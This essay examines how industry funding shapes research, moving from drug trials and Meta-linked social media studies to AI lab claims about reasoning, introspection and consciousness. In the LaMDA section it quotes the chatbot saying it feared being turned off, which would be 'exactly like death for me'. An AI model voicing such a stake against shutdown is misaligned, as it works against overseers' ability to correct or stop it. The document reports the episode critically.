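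Company trials also do better on some measures of openness. Among the trials Siena and colleagues examined, a full protocol was available for 92% of those funded only by industry, compared with 72% of the others. Their statistical analysis plans were also more likely to be shared. But other researchers could already use the data from just 1 of the 303 trials funded only by industry, compared with 15 of the other 297.

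Industry-funded studies sometimes report smaller effects than other studies. *Some Salt with Your Statin, Professor?* (Macleod, 2014) discusses such a finding by Lisa Bero and colleagues in preclinical research, which comes before tests on people. A likely reason is that an error at this stage costs the company money, whereas an exaggerated result in a late trial can help it sell the drug.

These are good arguments against dismissing company trials, but they don't remove the problem. VIGOR was a large randomized trial published in a leading journal, yet its comparison with naproxen left the most important safety question open.

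### What carries over to AI

Some of the mechanisms that bias sponsored drug research apply to AI research much better than the numbers from medicine do. An AI lab that evaluates its own model can choose weak competitors, pick the test on which the model does best, or leave out a bad result. But no one has compared hundreds of matched AI studies by sponsor, so a reader can't assume that lab papers are 1.27 times as likely to favor the lab.

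Most lab papers also resemble the trials in which the funder had the most control. The lab's employees design the study, run it and write it up, and the company decides whether to release it. Judging by the evidence from drug trials, readers should worry more about this arrangement than about a grant to a professor who makes those decisions independently.

Ghostwriting is probably a smaller problem in AI than in the drug industry. A drug company has a reason to put a university's name first, since American doctors in one experiment discounted company-funded trials. At the computing conference WSDM, reviewers favored papers from famous technology companies, so an AI lab may gain more from signing its work than from hiding its part in it. AI labs also post their papers online for free, so they don't need to buy reprints. They promote their findings by announcing them and giving reporters early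 access.

The largest difference is what outsiders can check. The FDA's records let researchers count the antidepressant trials that never appeared in a journal. For a paper on whether Claude can introspect, nobody outside Anthropic has a list of all the experiments the company tried. Antidepressant trials also have a standard outcome, a drop of at least half in a patient's depression score, usually after eight weeks. Anyone who compares a trial's protocol with the published paper can see whether the outcome was replaced. Research on machine introspection or consciousness has no agreed outcome and usually no registered protocol, so outsiders couldn't detect a similar change.

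It is also harder to say which result an AI lab would want. Cochrane could count favorable results because a drug company plainly gains when a study finds that its drug works. The same method could work for AI safety tests, where a lab gains if its model passes. But a lab might attract attention by suggesting that its model could be conscious, or avoid awkward questions about how it treats the model by denying that it is conscious. Two labs could have opposite interests, and one lab's interest could change when it releases a new product. Researchers who wanted to measure sponsorship bias in papers on AI consciousness would first have to establish what each lab stood to gain when it published.

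## What social media research shows about company ties

Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, see companies' exclusive control over data as the main difference between social media and the drug and food industries. A university with enough money can run its own trial of a drug, but only Meta can change what Facebook shows its users. Outsiders face the same obstacle in studying AI, which makes social media a closer parallel to AI than the drug and food industries are.

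In 2009 David Lazer and other early computational social scientists, who study society through large digital records, feared a future with "a privileged set of academic researchers presiding over private data". *Commercial Determinants of Replication Infeasibility in Computational Social Science* (Matias, Waldrip and Lazer, 2026) measures how far this has happened in studies of technology platforms published in three leading general science journals. Other scientists could replicate only 26% of the studies today, and 34% relied on special arrangements with a company.

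Access has also become harder. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, and that X told some researchers to delete their data or pay $42,000 a month. Even when companies agree to share data, it can be late or incomplete. Academics who joined a Meta data-sharing program called Social Science One waited almost two years for the data. Several papers had been published before someone discovered that nearly half of the users with identified political preferences were missing. Nothing suggests that Meta did this on purpose, but researchers had no other data to check against.

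### Ties that readers can't see

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* measures how many papers have company ties, including ties that authors don't disclose. It covers 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. A tie counted if Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had employed or funded an author, or if an author had collaborated with the company's staff, within the period that the journal's disclosure rules cover. That period is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. The researchers searched OpenAlex and the companies' public lists of awards, and confirmed each funding and employment tie by hand.

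| Where one could find the tie | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Author's affiliation | 8% |
| Competing-interest statement | 13% |
| Anywhere in the paper | 20% |
| Paper or public records | 49% |

A reader who took every paper without a visible tie to be independent would therefore be wrong about

(49 − 20) / (100 − 20) ≈ 36%

of the time. An explicit denial doesn't help much. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie anyway.

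Most of these authors probably weren't hiding anything. The most common tie was past collaboration, and many scientists may not think of a joint paper with a Google employee as an interest to declare. The 49% figure depends on treating such collaboration as an interest. It also includes ties to any of the four companies, so a Microsoft grant would count for a paper about Twitter.

Half of the papers had a tie but only 21% of the authors did, because a paper counts if even one of its authors has a tie. If authors teamed up at random, a paper with three of them would have a 1 − 0.79³ ≈ 51% chance of including someone with a tie. The ties were also concentrated, with a tenth of the authors accounting for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie, so journalists and officials may have trouble finding a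 prominent expert on social media who is independent. As with the AI scholars whom newspapers quote, it is unclear whether prominence attracts ties or results from them.

The count could well be too low. The researchers compared public records with the CVs of scientists who had edited these papers, and found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those scientists. The true share of tied papers need not be seven times higher, since many of the missing years probably belong to people with a known tie. But the search would also have missed unrestricted gifts, shares and consulting work.

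Outsiders can't easily check the classification, because the researchers withheld their data to protect the people in it. They disclosed that one of them had worked on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, and that the University of Washington center to which two of them belong has received money from Microsoft.

### How the 80% estimate works

Editors and reviewers have ties too. The researchers identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the papers, and 34% had a tie to one of the companies. Tied editors handled 35% of these papers, and none of the published articles mentioned the editor's tie. About 11% of those papers, or roughly six, came from the editor's own current or recent co-authors. The researchers found no such case among editors without ties.

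Journals seldom name reviewers, but 49 papers listed 82 who had agreed to be identified. Of these reviewers, 29.9% had a company tie recent enough to require disclosure, though they may have disclosed it to the editors privately.

From these figures the researchers estimate what they call industrial saturation, the share of papers with a company tie among the authors, the editor or the reviewers. They count 194 papers with a known author or editor tie. For the other 101, they assume two anonymous reviewers each, who are as likely to have ties as the named ones. The chance that at least one of the two has a tie is

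1 − (1 − 0.299)² ≈ 51%,

which adds about 51 papers and brings the total to 245 of 295, or 83%. The published estimate is slightly lower, at 79.9%, with a plausible range of 74% to 85%.

The last part of this estimate depends on the assumption about anonymous reviewers. People who agree to be named may be more senior than other reviewers, and senior researchers have more ties. If only 10% of anonymous reviewers had a tie, 72% of papers would have at least one by the same calculation. If none did, the figure would be 66%, still a majority. But a tie is only an opportunity for influence, and the study did not test whether papers with ties reached conclusions that favored the companies.

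### Attention and choice of topic

Papers whose authors had company ties received about twice as much attention on average as the others. They had more academic citations and more mentions in policy documents, news stories, social media posts and Wikipedia. The researchers don't claim to know why, but mention unique data, company publicity and the kind of scientist that companies fund as possible reasons. More than half of the tied papers didn't show the tie, so a company's name on the page can't explain the attention those papers received.

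The researchers also sorted the papers into five topics by the sources they cite. Company ties were more common than expected in work on people who share misinformation, which often tests whether participants would pass on a false headline. Ties were rare in work on platform dynamics, such as how a network's structure affects what spreads. In work on mental health, political behavior and social network analysis, they were about as common as in the whole sample.

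We would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that blames users rather than products. But companies may have either changed what scientists study or supported scientists who already had those interests. People who model networks may also have had less need of a company's help. The tied papers' concentration in misinformation doesn't explain their lead in citations, because the misinformation papers had half as many citations each as the platform papers.

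### Influence without fraud

Companies can change a field's conclusions without changing anyone's mind if they support scientists whose approach already suits them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who also counted the ties, call this industrial selection. Suppose, in an invented example, that ten honest teams study whether a platform harms its users. Five run short experiments, which find harm one time in five, and five follow people for years and find it three times in five. If each team writes one paper, 4 of the 10 will report harm. Now a company funds only the teams running short experiments, and each of them writes three papers while the other teams still write one. The share of papers reporting harm falls from 40% to 30% (6 of 20), although no team has changed its methods or results.

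One reason to expect such a difference between methods is that depression or political hostility may build up over years of use, and a few weeks away from a platform are unlikely to undo either.

Standards of proof can also differ, and one complaint is that a claimed benefit was held to a lower standard than a later finding about voting. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong less than 10% of the time. A later project with academics found that leaving Facebook before the 2020 US election was associated with a 2.6% reduction in votes for Donald Trump. Correcting for the number of outcomes tested raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the researchers classed the result as not significant. This correction is good practice, since 20 tests at the usual 5% level will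 produce one false alarm on average.

A company can also stop research before there is anything to publish. Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate in written answers that company lawyers reviewed work on sensitive subjects, including harm to children, at every stage. Sattizahn said the lawyers often ruled out whole studies because having the data would be "risky" for Meta. When former and current staff accused Meta of deleting evidence about children, the company replied that any deletions would have protected minors' privacy.

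A company's published successes are hard to judge without also seeing its failures. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts. But the bans came during a surge in hate speech in 2020, and hate speech then declined on other platforms too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues knew of no paper in which Facebook described an intervention that had not worked.

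Their article is an argument with examples, so it shows how influence can happen but not how often it does. They also state some disputed claims as fact, such as that Google fired Timnit Gebru.

### The 2020 election studies

The project on the 2020 election was the most ambitious attempt to study a platform from inside while protecting academics from its owner's influence. Two professors, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, led the outside team and chose 15 colleagues, including Lazer. Meta, then called Facebook, promised not to pay them or restrict their questions or conclusions (Facebook, 2020). It did fund the research, and its employees were co-authors. Meta could not block a result, and the academics leading each paper registered their plans in advance and had the final say on the analysis and text.

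In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) changed the feeds of about half of 23,377 consenting users for three months. Politically like-minded sources fell to 36% of the content in those feeds, compared with 54% for the other users. The change had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of political attitudes. The team could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, roughly enough to move a person from the 50th to the 55th percentile.

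Another experiment replaced the algorithmic feed with one that showed the newest posts first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues reported that users then spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and saw more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes hardly changed. A later paper, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, found that removing political ads for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarization or turnout.

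Not every result favored Meta. González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues concluded that Facebook's algorithm increased the separation between what liberals and conservatives saw. Solomon Messing of New York University disputed this in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), arguing that the overall increase disappeared when the analysis used individual web pages instead of whole sites. González-Bailón and colleagues replied that the increase remained for posts from Facebook users and pages, while the algorithm reduced separation in groups.

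Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, spent more than 500 hours as a neutral observer of the project. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but said it had "independence by permission", and he did not recommend the arrangement as a model. A university that employed some of the academics had described the same access as "no-strings-attached", according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*.

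Wagner described the conditions on the academics' work in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics never held the raw data on individual users. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let them invent new features to test. One team asked for data on who follows whom and understood the answer to be no. After a journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding or Meta's staff had answered only the exact question asked.

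Meta's researchers also recommended first finishing the experiments they expected to show the smallest effects. These were the quickest to analyze, so the order had an innocent reason, but it meant that the first headlines largely cleared Facebook. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that its platforms do not "alone" cause harmful polarization. Wagner objected that no serious researcher had claimed that they alone did. Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker protested.

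### A feed that changed during the experiment

The main dispute about these studies is over the feed that Guess and colleagues compared with the time-ordered one. After the election on November 3, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the experiment ran until December 23, so its control group had an unusual feed for more than half of the time. Guess and colleagues didn't report the changes in their paper.

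Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the time-ordered one. In a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues saw the share of views going to untrustworthy news fall by about 24% around the time of the changes. One can estimate roughly what this implies. Set the time-ordered feed's share of untrustworthy content at 100, which makes the algorithmic feed's share 59. If the changes cut that share by 24% for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the share u under the ordinary algorithm solves

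u × (40 + 51 × 0.76) / 91 = 59, so u ≈ 68.

The ordinary algorithm would then have shown 32% less untrustworthy content, a smaller but still clear advantage. This figure is only illustrative, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and a surge of election falsehoods may have hidden part of the drop.

The criticism applies most strongly to the findings about what people saw. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that it could affect other results too, but they had no data on political attitudes. *Is big tech harming society?* (Graham, 2024) describes a reply in which the original authors accepted that a different change to the algorithm might have given different results, but maintained that their findings held.

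*Science* published the criticism with an editorial, *Context matters in social media*, by Thorp and Vinson (2024). Thorp, the editor in chief, saw no need for a correction but wanted people who cited the paper to know of the concerns, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the changes "secret", but Meta says it told the researchers about them at the time. If Meta is right, the academics share responsibility for not reporting them. Registering the analysis plan in advance could not have prevented the problem, because it did not commit Meta to keeping its product the same.

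Researchers have continued to argue over who controlled the measurements. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* objects that academics relied on Meta's classifiers, which outsiders can't reproduce. For example, Nyhan and colleagues used a Facebook classifier to label users liberal or conservative, though they disclosed this and compared its labels with users' own answers. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025) agree that companies have too much power over data but deny that the project let Meta control how researchers coded their variables.

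Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Facebook and Instagram have changed too much since 2020 for rerunning the experiments to settle the matter. The closest substitute, a study of X that researchers conducted without the company, found that the platform's algorithm moved users' political opinions to the right, according to PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026). Independence may not explain the different result, since X is a different platform with different users. The researchers also suspected that the earlier studies had found nothing because an algorithm's effects on behavior persist when it is temporarily switched off. Nyhan and colleagues had similarly acknowledged that their experiment could not capture the effects of years of earlier Facebook use.

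## Lab claims about machine reasoning, introspection and consciousness

Social media companies can decide who studies their platforms because they hold the data, whereas how much outsiders can check about language models depends on the question. Anyone can pay to test a commercial model on a puzzle, but only its maker can examine its internal workings, and researchers have no agreed test for whether it is conscious. Companies and academics have both published on all of these questions, so one can compare how readers received their claims. A few selected pairs of claims can illustrate how a company's name might affect reception, but they can't measure the effect. Nobody seems to have counted the citations or news stories that each side received.

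### Apple's puzzle tests

In June 2025 six Apple researchers, including Shojaee and Mirzadeh, published *The Illusion of Thinking*. The paper tests reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long series of steps before they answer. These models had done well on mathematics and programming tests, but the questions might have been in their training data. The researchers therefore used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually, and wrote programs to check every move.

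The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of N disks sits on one of three pegs, and the player must move it to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the work. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks. Marcus, a scientist who has long criticized this kind of AI, writes in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that it succeeded less than 80% of the time with seven disks and hardly ever with eight. The accuracy of models from OpenAI and DeepSeek also collapsed.

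Two other results were harder to explain. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the models' accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. They also did no better when they were given the solution method and only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models fail to develop reasoning that generalizes beyond a certain complexity.

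The models also did much worse on some short puzzles than on long ones. Claude could make about 100 correct moves in a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, but only about four in River Crossing. In that puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Claude failed even with three actor-agent pairs, a version that takes just 11 moves. The team suspected that the models had seen fewer River Crossing solutions in training because these are rarer on the web.

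University researchers had already reached similar conclusions. Marcus credits Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, with perhaps the first demonstration that a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, had this kind of problem. The Apple paper cites that 2024 work, the same group's 2022 paper *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan*, and a 2024 paper by Nezhurina and colleagues whose title refers to a "complete reasoning breakdown" on simple tasks. Apple's contribution was to raise the difficulty in small steps and examine the reasoning as well as the answers.

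### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Critics replied within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) first objected that the models might have reached their output limits, or stopped early because they expected to reach them. He cites a run in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and considered output limits of 64,000 and 100,000 tokens. The table applies his estimate, and its last column shows how often a hypothetical model would finish without a mistake if it had a 99.9% chance of getting each move right, independently of the others.

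| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0% |

The output limit makes 15 disks impossible, but a list of moves for eight disks fits easily. Lawsen accepts this, and suggests that the models stop too early based on wrong estimates of their output limits. In a later version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed puzzles with more than 12 disks and responded that with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came at around move 40 of 255. A wrong move at that point is an error regardless of any estimate of the answer's length.

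The last column of the table is relevant to a different argument, that a sudden collapse reveals a lack of real reasoning. A model with a small, constant error rate would also go from usually right to almost always wrong over a few disks. But Claude's decline was steeper than that. If it solved 80% of the seven-disk puzzles, a constant error rate would predict that it solved

0.80^(255/127) ≈ 0.64,

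or 64%, of the eight-disk ones. It solved hardly any, so accumulated slips can't be the whole explanation. Nor can the randomness with which models choose words. When the Apple team turned this off in DeepSeek's R1, the model collapsed at eight disks, whereas with randomness it had still solved 18.2% of those puzzles.

Lawsen's second objection was right. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, and Apple had counted the models as failing these cases. Shojaee and colleagues dropped them but kept their conclusion, because most of the models had already failed with three pairs.

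Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and reported very high accuracy, but ran too few trials for reliable statistics. The Decoder summarizes a related argument by Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Chan argued that people catch balls by using learned shortcuts, not by solving equations, and that a model may likewise be showing good judgment when it writes a program instead of listing 32,000 moves. Chan also asked why anyone should assess a language model without the tools it normally has.

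The Apple team answered that a mathematics teacher who makes students integrate by hand already knows the answer and wants to find out whether the students understand the method. The same question arises for Lawsen's test, since programs for the Tower of Hanoi are all over the web and a model could have memorized one without understanding it. Mirzadeh cared more that the models failed even when they had the method in front of them, and he told Marcus that the team was not claiming that people have no limits. By this stage the two sides agreed on most of the facts, but no puzzle could settle their disagreement about whether reasoning means finding a method or carrying it out reliably.

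### A joke that readers took for Anthropic's reply

Lawsen had meant the comment as a joke. He had Claude write most of it, and a note in the paper says that Claude deserved to be first author but that the preprint server's rules forbid this. The first version contained mathematical errors, but the comment went viral anyway, and the technology site Fudzilla praised its "surgical precision". In an essay quoted by Kellogg (2025) in *Bluesky Thread*, Lawsen says a researcher told him that conferences regularly receive submissions of about this quality, which made the satire "indistinguishable from what many people are aiming to pass off as legit".

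Some readers also wrongly attributed the comment to Anthropic. Lawsen worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, but AI Central's newsletter *The Anthropic Rebuttal* presented the arguments as Anthropic's, with phrases such as "Anthropic emphasizes" and "Anthropic demonstrates", presumably because Claude had helped write the comment. This made a private person's joke look like a dispute between two companies. A reader who believed the newsletter could have trusted the comment more because Anthropic knows its own models, or less because Apple had made one of them look bad.

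After it emerged that the comment was a joke, Marcus used this to defend Apple in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, calling the comment error-ridden. It did contain errors, but it was right that some of the puzzles were impossible, and Apple changed its paper. The author's intentions and lack of standing in the field did not affect whether he was right about the puzzles, because anyone can work out whether six pairs can cross the river.

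### What later tests found

Apple tested the companies' closed models mostly through the same paid interfaces that other customers use, so other researchers could repeat the tests. Marcus's readers also ran their own tests, though single successes are weak evidence of how often a model fails. One commenter got a correct eight-disk solution from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and another reported success with nine disks but wondered whether OpenAI had adjusted its model after the publicity.

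A more careful replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, came from a public institution, the Spanish National Research Council. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that long answers were no longer a problem. Over ten trials at each size, the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies working together began to struggle at four disks and often moved pieces back and forth endlessly. In River Crossing, by contrast, Gemini succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat that held four when the team used only solvable versions. The hardest versions had four or five pairs and a boat that held three, where very few sequences of moves work.

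This replication supports part of each side's case. The output limit doesn't explain the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, but Apple's River Crossing results were a poor guide to what reasoning models in general could do. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also avoided the dispute about long answers by stopping at eight disks. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models, whose reasoning researchers could read.

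Another team got a system of language models through a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, with more than a million moves, without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how it gave each move to a separate call to a model, discarded answers that showed warning signs, and repeated the question until one answer was k votes ahead. A simplified calculation shows why this works. If each vote is right with probability p, there is only one possible wrong answer, and the votes are independent, then the wrong answer wins with probability

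1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k).

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the chance of an error on any one move is about 1 in 96 million, so the chance of any error in 1,048,575 moves is about 1%. A single model with the same accuracy and no voting would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves. But the researchers divided up the task themselves, so their success shows that errors can be fixed, but not whether one model can carry out a long plan alone.

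Newer models fail at higher levels of complexity than older ones, but they can still fail abruptly. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and found abrupt declines, often of more than 50 percentage points. The researchers, who work at universities in Bangladesh and the United States, take abruptness as a sign that a model relies on rough patterns rather than a method. But their formula for the Tower of Hanoi, which multiplies together the chances of getting each move right, shows that a sharp drop could also come from rare errors on individual moves.

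In October 2026, *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4, given enough reasoning, was almost perfect on logic problems about what is in front of or behind what, with chains of up to 1,024 steps. With chains of 2,048, it answered 94% correctly in the original wording and 65% in a logically equivalent wording. The longer test also changed how the problems were presented, which may account for some of the drop. Anyone judging by Apple's eight-disk result alone would badly underestimate such a model, though its answers still depended on differences in wording that shouldn't matter.

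By then reasoning models had also won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), John Pavlus contrasts these successes with Apple's critique and concludes that the science is far from settled. The successes refute any claim that such models can't solve hard problems, but they are compatible with Apple's narrower finding that the models of early 2025 could not reliably follow a simple procedure for long.

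### Whether Apple's name made a difference

Apple had no special access to Claude or o3-mini, and a university could have run most of the same experiments, so Apple's data and models can't explain why its paper became famous. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues note that the paper quickly drew coverage in *The Guardian* and *The Wall Street Journal*. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?* quotes an early social media post that began "Apple just proved", naming the company rather than the researchers. The post went on to say that such models don't reason at all, which is more than the paper claims.

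Other explanations are just as plausible. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison thought the paper got far more attention than it deserved, and credited its title, which appealed to people who already considered language models overhyped. Its timing also helped, because it appeared just days before Apple made AI announcements, according to the Australian Computer Society's *Puzzles break advanced AI models, Apple research finds*, and reporters were presumably watching the company then. Marcus, who had argued since 1998 that neural networks break down outside their training data, also promoted the paper widely. Apple's name probably helped, since "Apple says AI can't think" is a more surprising headline than the same statement from a longtime academic critic, but nobody has tested this.

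Some coverage made clear that Apple's result was not the only evidence. TechSpot's *AI flunks logic test* mentioned multiple studies in its headline, and The Decoder described a separate study with similar but less critical conclusions.

A few readers discounted Apple's paper because it came from a competitor. One commenter on a programmers' forum called it an excuse for not having competitive products. This suspicion is reasonable up to a point, because Apple was behind in AI and might have published a finding that made its rivals look worse whether or not it was true. The better-known critics didn't rely on this argument. Chan reproduced some of the results before writing *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, and Lawsen wrote about token limits and the paper's boat puzzles. However, Lawsen thanks Chan in the acknowledgements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement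 between two strangers would be.

Microsoft researchers had earlier made a claim in the opposite direction. In March 2023, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* described an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 as possibly a first, incomplete form of an AI with general intelligence. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, so it had a clear interest in the answer. Outsiders also couldn't rerun the paper's examples on the same system, because the researchers had used a version from before the public release. Apple's critics could rerun its tests on the same systems within a week, and this seems to have done more to correct Apple's paper than any doubts about the company's motives.

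### Introspection in closed and open models

Outsiders could not correct Anthropic's introspection paper as quickly. In the main experiment, Lindsey told Claude that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activity and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials Lindsey then injected a pattern of activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and the rest were controls with no injection. Lindsey counted a trial as a success if Claude reported an injected thought and named the concept correctly.

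In the successful trials, Claude reported something unusual before it had mentioned the concept its activity had been pushed toward. This order matters because a model pushed toward capital letters, for example, may start writing about them, and could then notice its own odd text and guess that its activity had been changed. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and some other models did so less often.

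The 20% rate would be uninformative if a model also claimed to notice a thought in 20% of the control trials, in which nothing was injected. A model is less likely to name the right concept by luck, because there are so many possible concepts. Lindsey was cautious about the rest of what Claude wrote, and thought it may have been embellishing in response to the prompt when it described the injected thought as "overly intense". Lindsey also thought it unclear how philosophical definitions of introspection should apply to such a model.

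*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the follow-up from 2026, printed its full prompts, which makes the test easier to repeat and criticize. The model learns from the prompt that it will receive an injected thought in half of the trials. A second language model then grades whether the first noticed a thought and, separately, whether it also named the thought. A third measure forces the tested model to name a concept. Separating these measures is useful because a model can notice that something is wrong without knowing what, as Lederman and Mahowald found in open models.

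Song, Hu and Mahowald had asked a different question seven months before Anthropic published. They gave 21 open models questions about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared the answers with the probabilities that the models assigned to the sentences. Agreement between the two isn't enough to show introspection, since a model could judge a sentence from general knowledge, as one person might predict another's opinion. Song and colleagues therefore used pairs of models that know almost the same things, and in outline calculated

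introspection = fit between A's answers and A's probabilities − fit between A's answers and B's probabilities,

where B is a near twin of model A. If the answers fit A's own probabilities with a correlation of 0.60 (an invented figure) and B's equally well, A has shown no special access to itself. They found no sign of such access.

These results are compatible. A model might detect a disturbance in its activity and still lack privileged knowledge of its grammar, much as a person can feel dizzy without knowing how they form sentences. Anthropic's models were also larger, commercial systems, unlike those in the other research.

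Academics were not the only ones to publish negative results. A year before Anthropic's claim of introspection, *Looking Inward* (2024) argued that models can learn about themselves by introspection, based on experiments that trained them to predict their own behavior. The same paper reports that the models could not predict properties of their longer answers and had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hints would sway them. The training also brought no clear improvement on other tests of self-knowledge. The paper suggests that a model may predict its answer by briefly simulating it, in which case it should do worse on long answers.

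The clearest difference in reception was timing. Anthropic's claim was in the news half a year before Singh and colleagues published their objections. Only part of that delay could be due to reputation, because the critics first had to build their own version of the experiment. The academic response was also not uniformly skeptical. Mahowald worked on both the negative study and the later, partly favorable replication, which suggests that he was judging the claim by the experimental results rather than by who reported them.

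### An employee's claim without the company's backing

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told *The Washington Post* that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, meaning it could have feelings. He based the claim on conversations with it. In one, quoted in The Conversation's *Is Google’s LaMDA conscious?*, LaMDA wrote that it feared being turned off and that this would be "exactly like death for me".

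Lemoine had first taken the evidence to Google. According to Fortune's *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* (2022), a vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, and the head of responsible innovation, Jen Gennai, rejected it. Google had already put Lemoine on leave when the newspaper's story appeared, and later fired him. Its spokesman told Android Central (*Engineer claims Google's AI is sentient*) that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that the company knew of nobody else who had made such claims.

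Outside experts sided with Google. Kahn (2022), in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*, wrote that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. His job at Google gave him access to LaMDA and made him newsworthy, but it did not persuade experts that LaMDA was sentient. Headlines could call him a "Google engineer" even when the articles reported that Google disagreed with him.

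Lemoine's claim was poorly received partly because his employer didn't support it, but also because his test was weak. Google pointed out that LaMDA tends to follow leading questions. A system trained on human writing will also produce human-sounding fears whether or not it feels them. A professor with the same transcripts would probably have received much the same response.

Google's denial that LaMDA was sentient deserved some scrutiny too. The company said there was "lots of evidence against" sentience, but its public statements didn't present that evidence, and outsiders couldn't look for it themselves because they had no access to LaMDA. Fortune (2022) reported that Google later said the system had been through 11 ethics reviews, but an ethics review doesn't necessarily test for consciousness. Google also had an interest in the answer, because it wanted people to find the chatbot convincing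 without worrying about its rights. A year before the denial, it had advertised LaMDA's ability to talk freely about a seemingly endless number of topics, according to ABC7 News' *No, Google's AI is not sentient*.

The philosophical response in The Conversation was narrower than Google's. It held that nothing in principle prevents a machine from having moral status, which leaves the general question open even if LaMDA's statements prove nothing.

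### Philosophers on Anthropic's model welfare work

Three years later, in 2025, the AI lab Anthropic raised the question itself by announcing a model welfare research program to study whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral concern. Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* doesn't claim that they do, but it cites a report by experts, including the philosopher David Chalmers, that treats consciousness in AI systems as a near-term possibility.

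In the announcement, Anthropic also discloses that it had supported an early project on which the report was based, so the company and the report are not fully independent sources. That support doesn't mean Anthropic controlled the report's conclusions, and Chalmers was famous long before the company existed. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that works with Anthropic to interview Claude about its preferences and well-being, is also not fully independent of the company.

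Anthropic then gave Claude the ability to end some conversations. According to Lawfare, many philosophers who work on AI welfare applauded this, reasoning much like people who are unsure whether fish can suffer but avoid eating them in case they do. If ending a conversation barely inconveniences users, one can support the feature without believing that Claude is conscious.

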